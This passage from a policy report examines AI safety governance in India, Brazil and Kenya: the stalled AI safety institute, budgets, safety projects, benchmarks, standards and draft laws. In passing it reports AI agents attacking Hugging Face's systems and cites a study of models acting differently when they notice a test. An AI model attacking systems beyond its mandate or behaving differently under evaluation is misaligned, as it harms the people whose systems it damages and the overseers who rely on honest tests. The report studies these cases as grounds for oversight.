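Official descriptions of the institute differ. In the Guidelines, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, wrote that the Mission "has instituted" it, and the committee called it "recently established". In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already working to build AI safety and trust among universities, startups, industry and government.

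Later evidence suggests that these descriptions were premature. Sixteen months after the announcement, the institute was still looking for a head. IndiaAI's *Director*, a job advertisement with a closing date of 2 June 2026, invited applications to lead the institute on a contract. The director's first listed duty includes "finalisation of its scope of work". The director would also set up the partnerships that make up the hub-and-spoke structure and recruit researchers, engineers and policy specialists.

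Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports remarks that Sudeep Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, made at a telecoms conference in New Delhi on 7 October 2026. Shrivastava said the Mission had thirteen projects under its Safe and Trusted AI pillar and meant to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute. This means that India had no formally constituted institute as of that date. The remarks are better evidence than a magazine's summary, because the Mission is incubating the institute and a senior official there would presumably know whether it had been constituted.

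Both accounts can be partly true. The Mission has paid universities and other partners for safety projects since before the January 2025 announcement, and officials seem to use the institute's name for all this work. In October there was still no central office to choose the partners' tasks, check their results and pass them to a regulator.

It is also hard to tell how much of the money goes to an institute. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) records ₹20.46 crore, a little over $2 million, for the Safe and Trusted AI pillar over five years, out of ₹10,371.92 crore for the whole Mission. The pillar's share, about 0.2 percent, has to cover the partners' projects as well as any spending on the institute itself. The whole pillar's budget is a small fraction of the British institute's.

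Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur who works on AI, complained in October that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. His claim covers the whole country and may be too sweeping if it includes university work on bias or Indian languages. But a functioning institute would be the obvious body to produce such a benchmark.

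The delay also limits India's role abroad. The Guidelines assign the institute to represent India in the international network, but India is not a member, although Kenya, with a far smaller AI industry, is one.

In India, "formal constitution" could mean that the ministry creates the institute by executive order, registers it as a society or non-profit company, or asks Parliament to pass a statute. An executive order would be enough to give the institute a director, a budget and a list of tasks. Only a statute, or rules made under one, could let it compel a developer to hand over records.

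### The governance group that the ministry created

The governance group has a clearer status than the institute because the ministry published an order for it. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a memorandum dated 13 April 2026, names ten members and sets out their terms of reference. An office memorandum is an internal government instruction, so it can require officials to meet and report but places no duties on private companies.

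The group differs from the committee's proposal in ways that affect enforcement. The committee had suggested the principal scientific adviser as chair, but Vaishnaw took that role, with the junior technology minister as vice-chair and the scientific adviser as an ordinary member. The committee had also proposed including the central bank, the telecoms, securities and competition regulators, and the Data Protection Board, but the memorandum names none of them. Nadkarni noted in April that their absence had raised public questions about how complete the arrangement was.

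The omission is odd because these bodies are supposed to enforce whatever the group decides. The memorandum still directs the group to coordinate policy across regulators, and nothing prevents it from inviting them to a meeting. But a central bank official who sat in the group would hear of the institute's findings directly and have to explain to colleagues why the bank had not acted. Without that seat, communication depends on letters between offices.

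Instead of the regulators, the group has economic and security members, including the chief economic adviser, the secretary for economic affairs and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. Besides the governance tasks that the committee proposed, it must also draw up a ten-year roadmap for AI deployment, assess effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The category depends on the available data, skills and legal frameworks, and on how well workers could adjust.

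This sorting might become the group's most practical safety measure. The institute's tests could help decide a system's category, and a ministry planning to buy a system in the "defer" category would be expected to explain why. A private company could still go ahead with such a system unless a regulator stopped it.

The group cannot make rules, but having Vaishnaw as chair may partly compensate for this, because his ministry can make them under the Information Technology Act. With the minister's support, a recommendation from the institute could become a binding rule faster than if the institute had to persuade an independent regulator, though its adoption would also depend more on the politics of the time.

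The government set up the expert committee five days after the memorandum. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes it as an advisory body to the group. Krishnan chairs it. According to Nadkarni, its members include professors, Ravindran among them, and representatives of three technology industry associations. These associations know how companies build and sell AI, but their member companies would have to pay to comply with any strict rule the committee recommended.

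### The turn towards a law

The government repeated in a statement to the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that a single AI law for all sectors was not needed at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). It said existing laws and industry-specific regulators could deal with many of the risks.

Krishnan began to move away from this at a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July 2026, as Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. He said new rules under existing laws had been adequate for initial concerns such as deepfakes, but "we may need to make a new law". He added that the ministry had always promised to look at regulation when the time was right, and "it appears that the time is getting right". He gave no timetable.

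Shrivastava gave more specific reasons in the October speech that mentioned the institute's constitution, citing Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Shrivastava said these cases showed a dire need for proper regulation and guardrails.

The next day, 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for AI regulations. It would cover safety, security and retraining workers. But he also said that a law alone could not regulate AI, that India needed a "techno-legal approach", and that industry would have to do most of the regulating.

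"Techno-legal", a favourite term in Indian technology policy, means building a legal requirement into software so that the system itself prevents a breach. The committee's example was the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which India first used in finance. The system releases a customer's bank records to a lender only if the customer has given a digital consent token. A version for AI training would release personal data to developers on similar terms and keep an audit trail.

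The committee acknowledged that the privacy technology can make a model perform worse, and that the architecture has little influence over what a model does after training. The software also controls only the companies that use it. If a developer can train on data from elsewhere, somebody still has to use an ordinary legal power to make the system compulsory.

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks had crossed a threshold at which India should come up with a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). The consultation paper was now due "in the coming weeks". EconoTimes adds that Vaishnaw named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI rapidly, but set out no draft obligations for them.

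The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the paper's delay on the progress of advanced models. The delay came amid global concern about AI and encryption. The ministry's reason is plausible, since a paper drafted in October might already have needed revision. But advanced models are unlikely to stop changing, so the ministry will eventually have to publish anyway.

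Even if the paper came out promptly, the government would still have to collect responses, draft a bill, get it through both houses of Parliament and then write rules under it. Writing the rules alone can take a long time, as the data protection act suggests.

### What the law might cover

Part of the Indian debate is about whether to have new binding rules at all. In 2025, the government's position was to rely on guidance and existing law. The committee saw AI mainly as a way to raise productivity and extend services to more people, and feared that heavy compliance duties would hold back a young industry. Voluntary measures can also be changed quickly, and companies' experience with them can show which ones should become compulsory.

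The courts have given this position some support. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred people from using AI to exploit the name, image and voice of the film star Allu Arjun, and the Bombay High Court indicated that it would protect another actor, Kartik Aaryan, in a similar case. Neither court needed an AI statute. But a film star knows when someone has made a deepfake of him and can afford to sue, while a farmer who is refused a loan may never learn that a model was involved. The committee conceded that existing laws work only if enforcement is predictable and timely, and that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to oversee AI.

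Another position is that rules should be binding, but only on the deployment of AI systems. The Guidelines leave room for this, since the committee expected regulators to make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matured. The same model can be harmless in a translation app and dangerous in a hospital, and the hospital is subject to Indian law. A law of this kind could cover the sectors Vaishnaw listed, but it would miss uses that don't fit within one sector. A general chatbot that people use at home for medical, financial and legal advice has no obvious regulator, and the committee acknowledged that India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

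Binding oversight of frontier models would start with the developer. The incidents that Shrivastava cited are the best argument for it. Neither arose from how an Indian bank or hospital used a model, so rules for deployers would not have prevented them. The committee had also listed loss of control over AI among its main risks, and thought that autonomous agents might require India to rethink its whole approach.

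India would mostly be regulating foreign companies, which is difficult, but it is better placed to try than most emerging economies. The country has more than 900 million internet users, according to the Standing Committee, and Nadkarni cites an OpenAI report that ranks India among the top five countries for use of the company's reasoning features per paying user. A developer would hesitate to leave such a market. However, it could offer its ordinary products in India and withhold its most capable model, which may be the one that worries India most.

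Perhaps for this reason, Indian officials have mostly discussed frontier models as an international matter. Shrivastava objected to the United States and China settling safety rules between themselves and wanted India and other countries to take part. Vaishnaw asked the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. Such principles would not require an Indian statute, but India would need people who could run the evaluations, and it has announced an institute to do that work.

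## What do national AI programmes spend on safety standards and home-built tools?

India has set aside about 0.2 percent of its national AI programme's budget for safety, and Brazil has allocated less than 0.5 percent of its AI plan's budget to oversight and governance. India's safety money funds thirteen projects, including deepfake detectors and tests for bias. Official accounts up to October 2026 describe these projects as approved or in place, but do not name a regulator, bank or ministry that uses one. The evidence that tests designed abroad miss local faults comes mostly from academic studies, some of which are older than India's programme.

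### Where the money goes

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. The mission's aims included "indigenous tools" for safe AI, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. Indigenous tools are datasets, benchmarks and testing software that a country builds for its own languages, groups and conditions. The other aims were public computing power, Indian foundation models and finance for startups.

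Far more of the budget goes to those other aims. Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a government answer to Parliament, lists ₹4,563 crore for computing power, or 44 percent of the five-year total (a crore is ten million rupees). The centre for Indian models gets ₹1,971 crore, startups ₹1,943 crore, training ₹883 crore, applications ₹689 crore and datasets ₹200 crore. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets ₹20.46 crore, a fifth of the Mission's allowance for overheads and contingencies.

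Spending has fallen well short of these plans. The Mission spent only ₹19 crore in 2024–25, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) by Takshashila, a think tank in Bengaluru. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its total budget after three of its five years. Takshashila also found that more than 85 percent of some ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies had gone to Indian generative models. That share is more than 45 times the safety pillar's whole budget.

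A small share of spending on safety does not prove neglect, because safety would be a small part of almost any programme that buys AI chips in bulk. Chips are expensive, while a benchmark mainly requires salaries and a modest amount of computing. Some public spending on AI security also falls outside the Mission, for example in the national cybersecurity agency.

The absolute sum is more worrying. Divided equally among thirteen projects, the pillar's budget comes to less than $200,000 each, with nothing left for the AI Safety Institute. That might pay for a prototype and a few research students, but a deepfake detector also needs updating whenever a better voice generator appears. India seems to have enough willing teams. The second call for projects drew more than 400 proposals and the ministry chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with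 Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but probably not all of them.

Brazil's plan divides its money similarly. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the plan at about $4.25 billion through 2028, so the oversight and governance share is at most $21 million. That could still be around ten times what India has set aside, but the categories differ. India's pillar funds research projects, while Brazil's "oversight and governance" could include the cost of preparing a law. The two researchers write for Eticas, which audits AI systems and would gain from larger oversight budgets, but their figure for Brazil's plan comes from the government.

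Kenya's National AI Strategy for 2025–2030 is harder to compare. Its main pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. It lists governance and ethics among the "enablers" that support those pillars, so any estimate of the share of spending that goes to safety depends on which activities one counts as safety.

### India's thirteen projects

The ministry chose eight projects in 2024 and announced the other five in October 2025.

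| Who builds it | What it is for |
|---|---|
| IIT Jodhpur | Making generative models "unlearn" material from their training |
| IIT Roorkee | Generating synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets |
| National Institute of Technology Raipur | Reducing bias in health care systems |
| DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Training models without exposing personal data |
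| IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Assessing the fairness of a model |
| Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for audits that involve the public |
| Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, for testing the transparency and risks of language models |
| IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Saakshya, for detecting deepfakes |
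| IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh | AI Vishleshak, for detecting audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures |
| IIT Kharagpur | Detecting fake voices in real time |
| Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Measuring gender bias in language models for farming |
| Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, for attacking generative AI systems to find their weaknesses |

Some of these tools have partners that could help bring them into use. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which works on three of them, writes technical standards for the telecoms department. A state forensic service is helping build AI Vishleshak and could use it in criminal cases. The gender-bias project has no such partner, so somebody would have to persuade the companies and ministries that run farming chatbots to adopt its test.

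The second call also invited proposals on watermarking and labelling, according to IndiaAI, but three of the five winning projects detect deepfakes and none works mainly on watermarking or labelling. Yet watermarks would help platforms meet their new labelling duty more than detectors would, because a generator adds a watermark when it creates a file, while a detector can only estimate afterwards whether the file is AI-generated.

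There is little sign so far that anyone uses the finished tools. *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary of a 27 July 2026 ministry release by the exam-preparation site Ease My Prep, lists the thirteen as approved projects but does not mention any tool being released or used. The summary may have left things out, and individual teams may have published code or papers on their own. Still, a ministry that wanted to strengthen citizens' trust would have had good reason to publicise a detector that the police or a bank had adopted.

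### How the tools work

The official lists give project titles and builders but few technical details. A real-time voice detector such as IIT Kharagpur's would normally cut a call into short slices and turn each slice into a picture of its frequencies over time. A classifier trained on recordings of real and synthetic speech then scores each slice for signs of synthetic speech. The software raises an alarm if the combined score passes a threshold.

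Setting that threshold is difficult because fakes are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is fake, and the detector catches 95 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 2 percent of real callers. In 100,000 calls it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 1,998 real people, so more than 95 percent of its alarms would be false. A bank could reasonably respond to such an alarm by asking another security question, but not by blocking the customer's account.

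The error rates also depend on the test recordings. A detector trained on studio English may do badly on Bengali spoken over a cheap phone, or on speech from a voice generator released last month. The builders therefore need to test it on languages, phones and generators absent from its training. AI Vishleshak's full title includes this aim as "domain generalization".

To test a farming chatbot for gender bias, a tester writes pairs of questions that are identical except for the farmer's gender, such as a request for advice on a tractor loan. The tester asks each question several times, because the model's answers vary. People who do not know which version produced each answer then rate it, for example on how detailed it is and whether it assumes that a husband owns the land. A consistent gap between the ratings for men's and women's versions is evidence of bias.

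Such a test needs to be in Indian languages. In Hindi, many first-person verbs show the speaker's gender, so a woman who asks how to treat her wheat may reveal that she is a woman without saying so. Translating her question into English would remove this cue, and the test could miss bias that Hindi-speaking women would face.

### What imported tests miss

Researchers had audited commercial face and speech recognition on Indian users before the IndiaAI Mission existed. Several followed *Gender Shades* (2018), an American study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that compared how accurately commercial systems guessed the gender of men and women with lighter and darker skin.

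*Two-Face* (2021) applied a similar test to a set of Indian faces. Face++, a Chinese service, had a gap of more than 10 percentage points between its accuracy for men and for women. Amazon's gap was under 4 points, and Microsoft's service had none. When the photographs were altered, for example to look like newsprint, Amazon's gap on the Indian faces grew to about 58 points, to the disadvantage of men, and Face++ became much less accurate for women. The alterations had little effect on how well Microsoft's service guessed gender, but it was the service most sensitive to them in another task.

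A buyer who relied on clean photographs might therefore have chosen Amazon's service and discovered the problem only when the service had to read low-quality scans of identity cards. The companies have had five years to change their services, so the figures are a poor guide to what they sell now. Testing with the kind of pictures an office actually receives is still useful.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite this audit and two others, one of four face-processing services and one of speech recognition. They conclude that in all three, systems that did well on Western benchmarks performed much worse on Indian faces and voices. Microsoft's system was equally accurate for Indian men and women, which suggests that the pattern has exceptions, at least for gender gaps. The speech audit also found that poor labels could distort results, because a tester with a wrong transcript will mark a correct answer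 as an error. Joint tests by the international network of institutes have also had scoring errors.

Their count leaves out *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023), which tested YouTube's automatic captions and OpenAI's Whisper on lectures from NPTEL, an Indian programme of free online courses. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, dropped or inserted, as a percentage of the words the lecturer said.

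The audit compared lecturers by gender, caste, native region and experience. For YouTube's captions, the median error rates of men and women differed by 0.9 percentage points, whereas an earlier audit of the same service had reported no significant difference. The gap is small, but the speakers were experienced and were lecturing in English. Speech recognition could be much less accurate for a farmer speaking a dialect into a phone, though this would need to be measured. An American test would be unlikely to cover differences by caste, since American speech datasets rarely record it.

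*IndicSafe* (2026) tested whether language models' safety training carries over from English by giving ten models culturally specific harmful requests in twelve Indian and other South Asian languages. How often the models refused varied by language, and they were especially unreliable in languages with little training text, problems that testing only in English would not have shown.

In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), all five models refused every harmful request in every Indian language tested. The study warns that such totals can hide weaknesses in particular languages, and it plans larger tests with longer conversations. A blunt request for something illegal is also easier to recognise than an insult that depends on knowing about caste. This result is therefore compatible with the previous one, though they seem to conflict. A perfect refusal score does not prove to a buyer that a model is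 safe in Tamil.

The same study tested the models on India's public digital services, with scenarios about Aadhaar (the national biometric identity system), UPI (instant payments) and DigiLocker (a store for official documents). Google's Gemma 2 and Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, scored 100 percent, Qwen 2.5 scored 60, Llama 3.1 scored 40 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 20. All the scores are multiples of 20, so there may have been very few scenarios. The models are also fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Even so, a foreign benchmark would have no questions about Aadhaar, and a clinic or village office with little money may well choose a small, old model.

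### Has India produced a safety benchmark?

Studies like these make it hard to accept Mayank Vatsa's complaint that India has no AI safety benchmark. Some may come from teams outside India, which would not count against his claim. But AI4Bharat, a research laboratory at IIT Madras, published the IndicAlign collection in 2024, which includes a set of harmful prompts called Toxic Matrix.

Toxic Matrix was designed mainly for training models to behave safely rather than as a benchmark, but other researchers have since used it to test models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models act differently when they notice a test, drew 199 English prompts from it at random. Claude Opus translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and native speakers checked a sample for fluency, cultural relevance and whether the harmful intent remained. The study collected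 47,880 answers from four models. Because each prompt exists in all six languages, a difference between answers is more likely to come from the language than from the question.

*IndicFairFace* (2026) is a set of Indian faces, balanced by region, for finding geographical bias in models that process both images and text. Its builders removed cartoons, black-and-white portraits and pictures with too few skin-coloured pixels. The skin-colour filter needs checking, because software that recognises lighter skin more easily could remove darker-skinned people the dataset is supposed to represent.

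Another project, *IndicGuard* (2026), built a dataset and a guard model, a separate model that checks a chatbot's messages and blocks harmful ones. It argues that most safety data reflect Western norms and English usage, and so miss harms tied to religion or social rank. Even a home-built tool may rely on a foreign test to show that it works. To show that the guard did not block too much, its builders used XSTest, a foreign benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and reported no wrongful refusals.

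Vatsa's other complaint is more convincing. According to Business Standard, he told the same conference that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. A benchmark affects how companies build models when developers publish their scores on it, buyers ask for them, or a regulator requires them. India has research datasets but no official benchmark with that influence. The projects at IIT Jodhpur, where Vatsa works, deal with unlearning and deepfakes, so they would not provide one even if they succeeded.

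### From tools to standards

A standard can give a tool this kind of influence by specifying which test companies should run and how they should report the result. National standards bodies, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards, can write their own standards or adopt international ones. The best-known international standard for organisations that build or use AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023.

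ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. To comply, a company sets an AI policy, decides who is responsible for what, assesses risks, keeps records, and reviews and corrects its own procedures. A certification body inspects this work and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the certificate covers the company's processes and documents, not how its AI systems behave. The company behind the maternity-advice service could hold a valid certificate while its model misread the local expression for broken waters. The certificate would have some value, because a certified company should have a procedure for recording and correcting the error once a clinic reports it. But a government that accepted certificates in place of tests would learn very little about the service.

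Getting certified may also be harder in emerging economies. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the accreditation bodies behind the standard are almost all in rich countries, as are the certification bodies and most certified companies. India's accreditation body had only recently begun adapting its rules to cover the standard. A small company in another emerging economy might have to pay a foreign inspector for a certificate unfamiliar to its own customers.

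India also has a standard that covers how AI systems behave, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre's *Fairness Assessment and Rating of AI Systems*, published in 2023. A simple fairness test compares outcomes between groups. If a bank's model approves 60 of every 100 men who apply for a loan and 45 of every 100 women, the ratio is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. Under American employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Indian testers would need to choose their own threshold and decide which groups to compare, perhaps including caste, region and language. A low ratio would be a reason to investigate but not proof of unfairness, since the groups may differ in income or debts.

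Nandi (2025), a fellow at the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, argues in *AI Governance in India* that more organisations would adopt the fairness standard if India included it in audits alongside criteria such as ISO/IEC 42001. Nandi also wants rules on how auditors work and on their legal liability. Without liability, an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

### Do CERT-In's audit guidelines bind companies?

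On 4 November 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for security audits of AI systems. The guidelines cover government and private bodies in every sector (Business Standard, *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, 2026).

An organisation first rates each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk. The rating depends on how severe an incident could be, how much the system decides on its own, how sensitive and exposed its data are, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The rating determines how deep, frequent and independent the audits should be. Every audit should cover nine areas, including data quality, privacy, explainability, and bias and fairness. Organisations should also report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

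CERT-In's AI security audit guidelines are worded as duties, but they do not name the legal provision behind them, a starting date or any consequence for ignoring them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). The missing provision matters because CERT-In can issue both binding and non-binding texts. The law firm JSA (2026) traces the agency's powers to Section 70B of the Information Technology Act. One part of that section lets it publish guidelines and advisories, while another lets it give directions, and a company that disobeys a direction can face prosecution.

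The new audits therefore seem to be voluntary, at least until CERT-In issues a direction or a sector regulator requires them. But CERT-In's directions of April 2022 already require companies to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and to keep logs for 180 days. For such attacks, the new document mostly repeats an existing duty. The 2022 directions don't require a bank to report a loan model that rejects too many women, because that is not a cyber incident.

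The guidelines could still create demand for tools such as the one from IIIT Delhi, because they put bias on the same checklist as security, and auditors who follow them will need tests for it. They also make no exception for small firms with high-risk or critical systems. This is sensible for patients, since a startup's diagnostic tool can do as much harm as a large company's, but an independent audit will cost a startup a larger share of its money.

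### National tools and industrial policy

Home-built tests also have drawbacks. If twenty countries each demanded their own, developers would have to run twenty sets of tests, and the results would be hard to compare. Large companies could afford this better than small ones, and some might leave the smaller markets. A government could also design its tests to favour its own companies.

The Mission pays for AI models as well as safety tools, so India has a clear commercial interest in the results of safety tests. On 26 November 2026 Krishnan, of the technology ministry, launched Chariot-1, a set of Indian models that the Mission supports. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports an official statement that presents the models as sovereign technology and says they can process Indian text with up to 2.5 times fewer tokens (the pieces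 into which a model splits text) than OpenAI's software. The statement gives no safety results. One of the models generates speech in ten Indian languages, which IIT Kharagpur's detector would have to recognise. If the safety institute tests such models while the Mission still houses it, a bad result will embarrass the Mission.

This is a reason to give the testers some independence, but foreign tests would be a poor substitute because they would miss much of what the Indian studies found. Indian tests also don't necessarily favour Indian models. Google's model matched the Indian one on the questions about Aadhaar and UPI.

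Countries can avoid much of the duplication by sharing methods and supplying their own content. *Two-Face* used the same measure of accuracy on Indian faces as on other sets of faces, so its results can be compared across sets. Testers could agree on how to score a refusal, how many times to repeat a question and how to report errors, while each country wrote its own questions. The British institute's free Inspect software could run questions about Aadhaar as easily as ones about American tax forms. A developer would then need to set up its model for testing only once.

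The approach works less well when countries disagree about what counts as harm. People can agree that a wrong word in a transcript is an error, but a model's answer about a religious dispute may seem fair to one community and insulting to another. A government might also use "local norms" to mark down models that criticise it, as China's filing tests do with political content. Publishing the questions and scoring rules would let outsiders notice this, but developers could then train their models to pass. Testers can reduce that risk by keeping some questions secret and letting an independent panel inspect them.

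## What have Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Chile, Vietnam and others chosen?

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025, and both laws are now in force. Brazil's Congress has been working on one since 2023, and its courts have made binding AI rules for trials and elections. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but a Senate committee wants to drop the country's AI bill. Nigeria and Chile have AI bills but no AI law. None of the six countries has created an AI safety institute by statute.

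### Brazil

The Brazilian Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses, and require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems.

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system of AI regulation. Sector regulators would stay in charge of their own fields, and the ANPD would make rules and impose penalties where no sector regulator exists. It would therefore oversee general chatbots that people consult at home, which have no obvious regulator in India. A council would bring the regulators together, and a committee of experts would advise them.

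Under the Senate's text, regulators could fine a company up to R$50 million (about $9 million) per breach or 2 percent of its group's turnover in Brazil, and could also suspend a system. The bill does not create a counterpart to the British institute, so companies would do most of the testing and the ANPD would need to find people able to check it.

The Chamber has been slow to act. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing the report on the bill (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta also wanted to reach an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made, so agreeing beforehand could save time.

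Brazil's AI bill would require AI developers to pay the owners of copyrighted work, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies on 5 November, when Caldero described it. It probably has more opponents than a narrower bill would, because it covers both copyright and safety.

A partly overlapping bill on the rights of AI consumers also isn't law, but the Chamber's science and technology committee approved it in June. It provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

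Brazil has binding AI rules for particular fields. Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice, from 2025, governs how courts adopt AI and requires audits of their impact assessments. The council oversees the judges who would use the systems, so it could issue these rules without waiting for Congress.

Brazil's electoral court has banned deepfakes in campaigns since 2024, and a candidate who uses one can lose the seat. The court added further rules in Resolution 23.755 before the 2026 general election. Schwab and colleagues point out that these duties fall on whoever distributes synthetic campaign material, not on the developer of the model that produced it. A 2025 law increases the criminal penalty for psychological violence against women if the offender used AI to alter the victim's image or voice.

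The ANPD has also shown that it can act against a large foreign developer under existing law. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI and set a daily fine for noncompliance. It lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to give users clearer notice and an easier way to object. The ANPD could act because the case involved personal data. It would have had much weaker legal grounds if the problem had been Meta's model giving dangerous medical advice.

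### Kenya

Kenya joined the international network in 2024, before it had a national AI strategy. Philip Thigo, the government's special envoy for technology, represented the country at the San Francisco meeting (Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*).

Sources differ on whether a separate Kenyan institute exists. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) refers to a "Kenya AISI", which wrote tasks for one of the network's joint tests. But Kenya is not among the eleven jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues list as having an evaluation body. They include a body only if a legal or policy document names it. Most likely, a group of officials and researchers does the work under the institute's name without being a legal entity. Such a group can take part in tests abroad but would have no legal standing to demand records from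 companies in Kenya.

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, would have created a much stronger body. Its sponsor, Senator Karen Nyamu, argued that "we can't be consumers of AI without regulating it". The Senate published the bill in February. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) sets out its main provisions.

The bill would set up an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner to assess risks, audit systems before and after release, investigate complaints and keep a public register of high-risk systems. The office could inspect premises and records, require information from providers, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. Like the European AI Office, it would have both testers and legal powers. If the office found the maternity-advice error described earlier, it could order the clinic to correct it.

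The commissioner could also delegate powers to an existing regulator. The central bank, for example, could handle loan models, so the new office would not have to hire its own banking specialists.

The bill's high-risk class covers systems in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Under that wording, a chatbot that tells farmers when to plant maize could be in the same class as a system that diagnoses cancer. Both the provider and the deployer would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before a high-risk system is deployed. Deploying one without the assessment would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Company directors who knew of the offence and did too little to prevent it would also be guilty.

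The commissioner's independence would have limits. Parliament would have to approve the appointment, but the president could later remove the commissioner, on a minister's recommendation, for incompetence or misconduct. The office could also accept gifts and donations, and the digest mentions no bar on gifts from AI companies.

The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October. According to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026), the committee thought the fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi considers the concern reasonable because many Kenyan startups adapt open-source tools on thin margins and have no legal teams. The article also mentions a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, but the Senate's digest includes neither.

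The committee has a stronger case against the penalties than against the commissioner's office. Parliament could keep the office, remove the prison terms and limit the high-risk class to systems that affect someone's health, income or liberty. The committee has instead recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, because it wants a national policy first (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). As of 4 December, the full Senate had not voted on the recommendation.

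The recommendation fits the government's own plan. Kenya's AI strategy, published in March 2025, called for a policy and voluntary rules first and an act of Parliament as AI matured in the country, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The ministry in charge has since published a draft policy that would create a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the ministry. In June the Cabinet added its own committee to coordinate ministries.

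Kenya could thus end up with several bodies that coordinate AI policy and none that enforces it. The strategy also needs an estimated 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years, but the 2026/27 budget has no allocation specifically for it (Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026)).

No Kenyan regulator currently oversees AI as such, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A farmer could use that right if a model rejected his loan application, but a pregnant woman who received bad advice from a chatbot probably couldn't, because the chatbot made no decision about her.

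### Nigeria, Chile and South Africa

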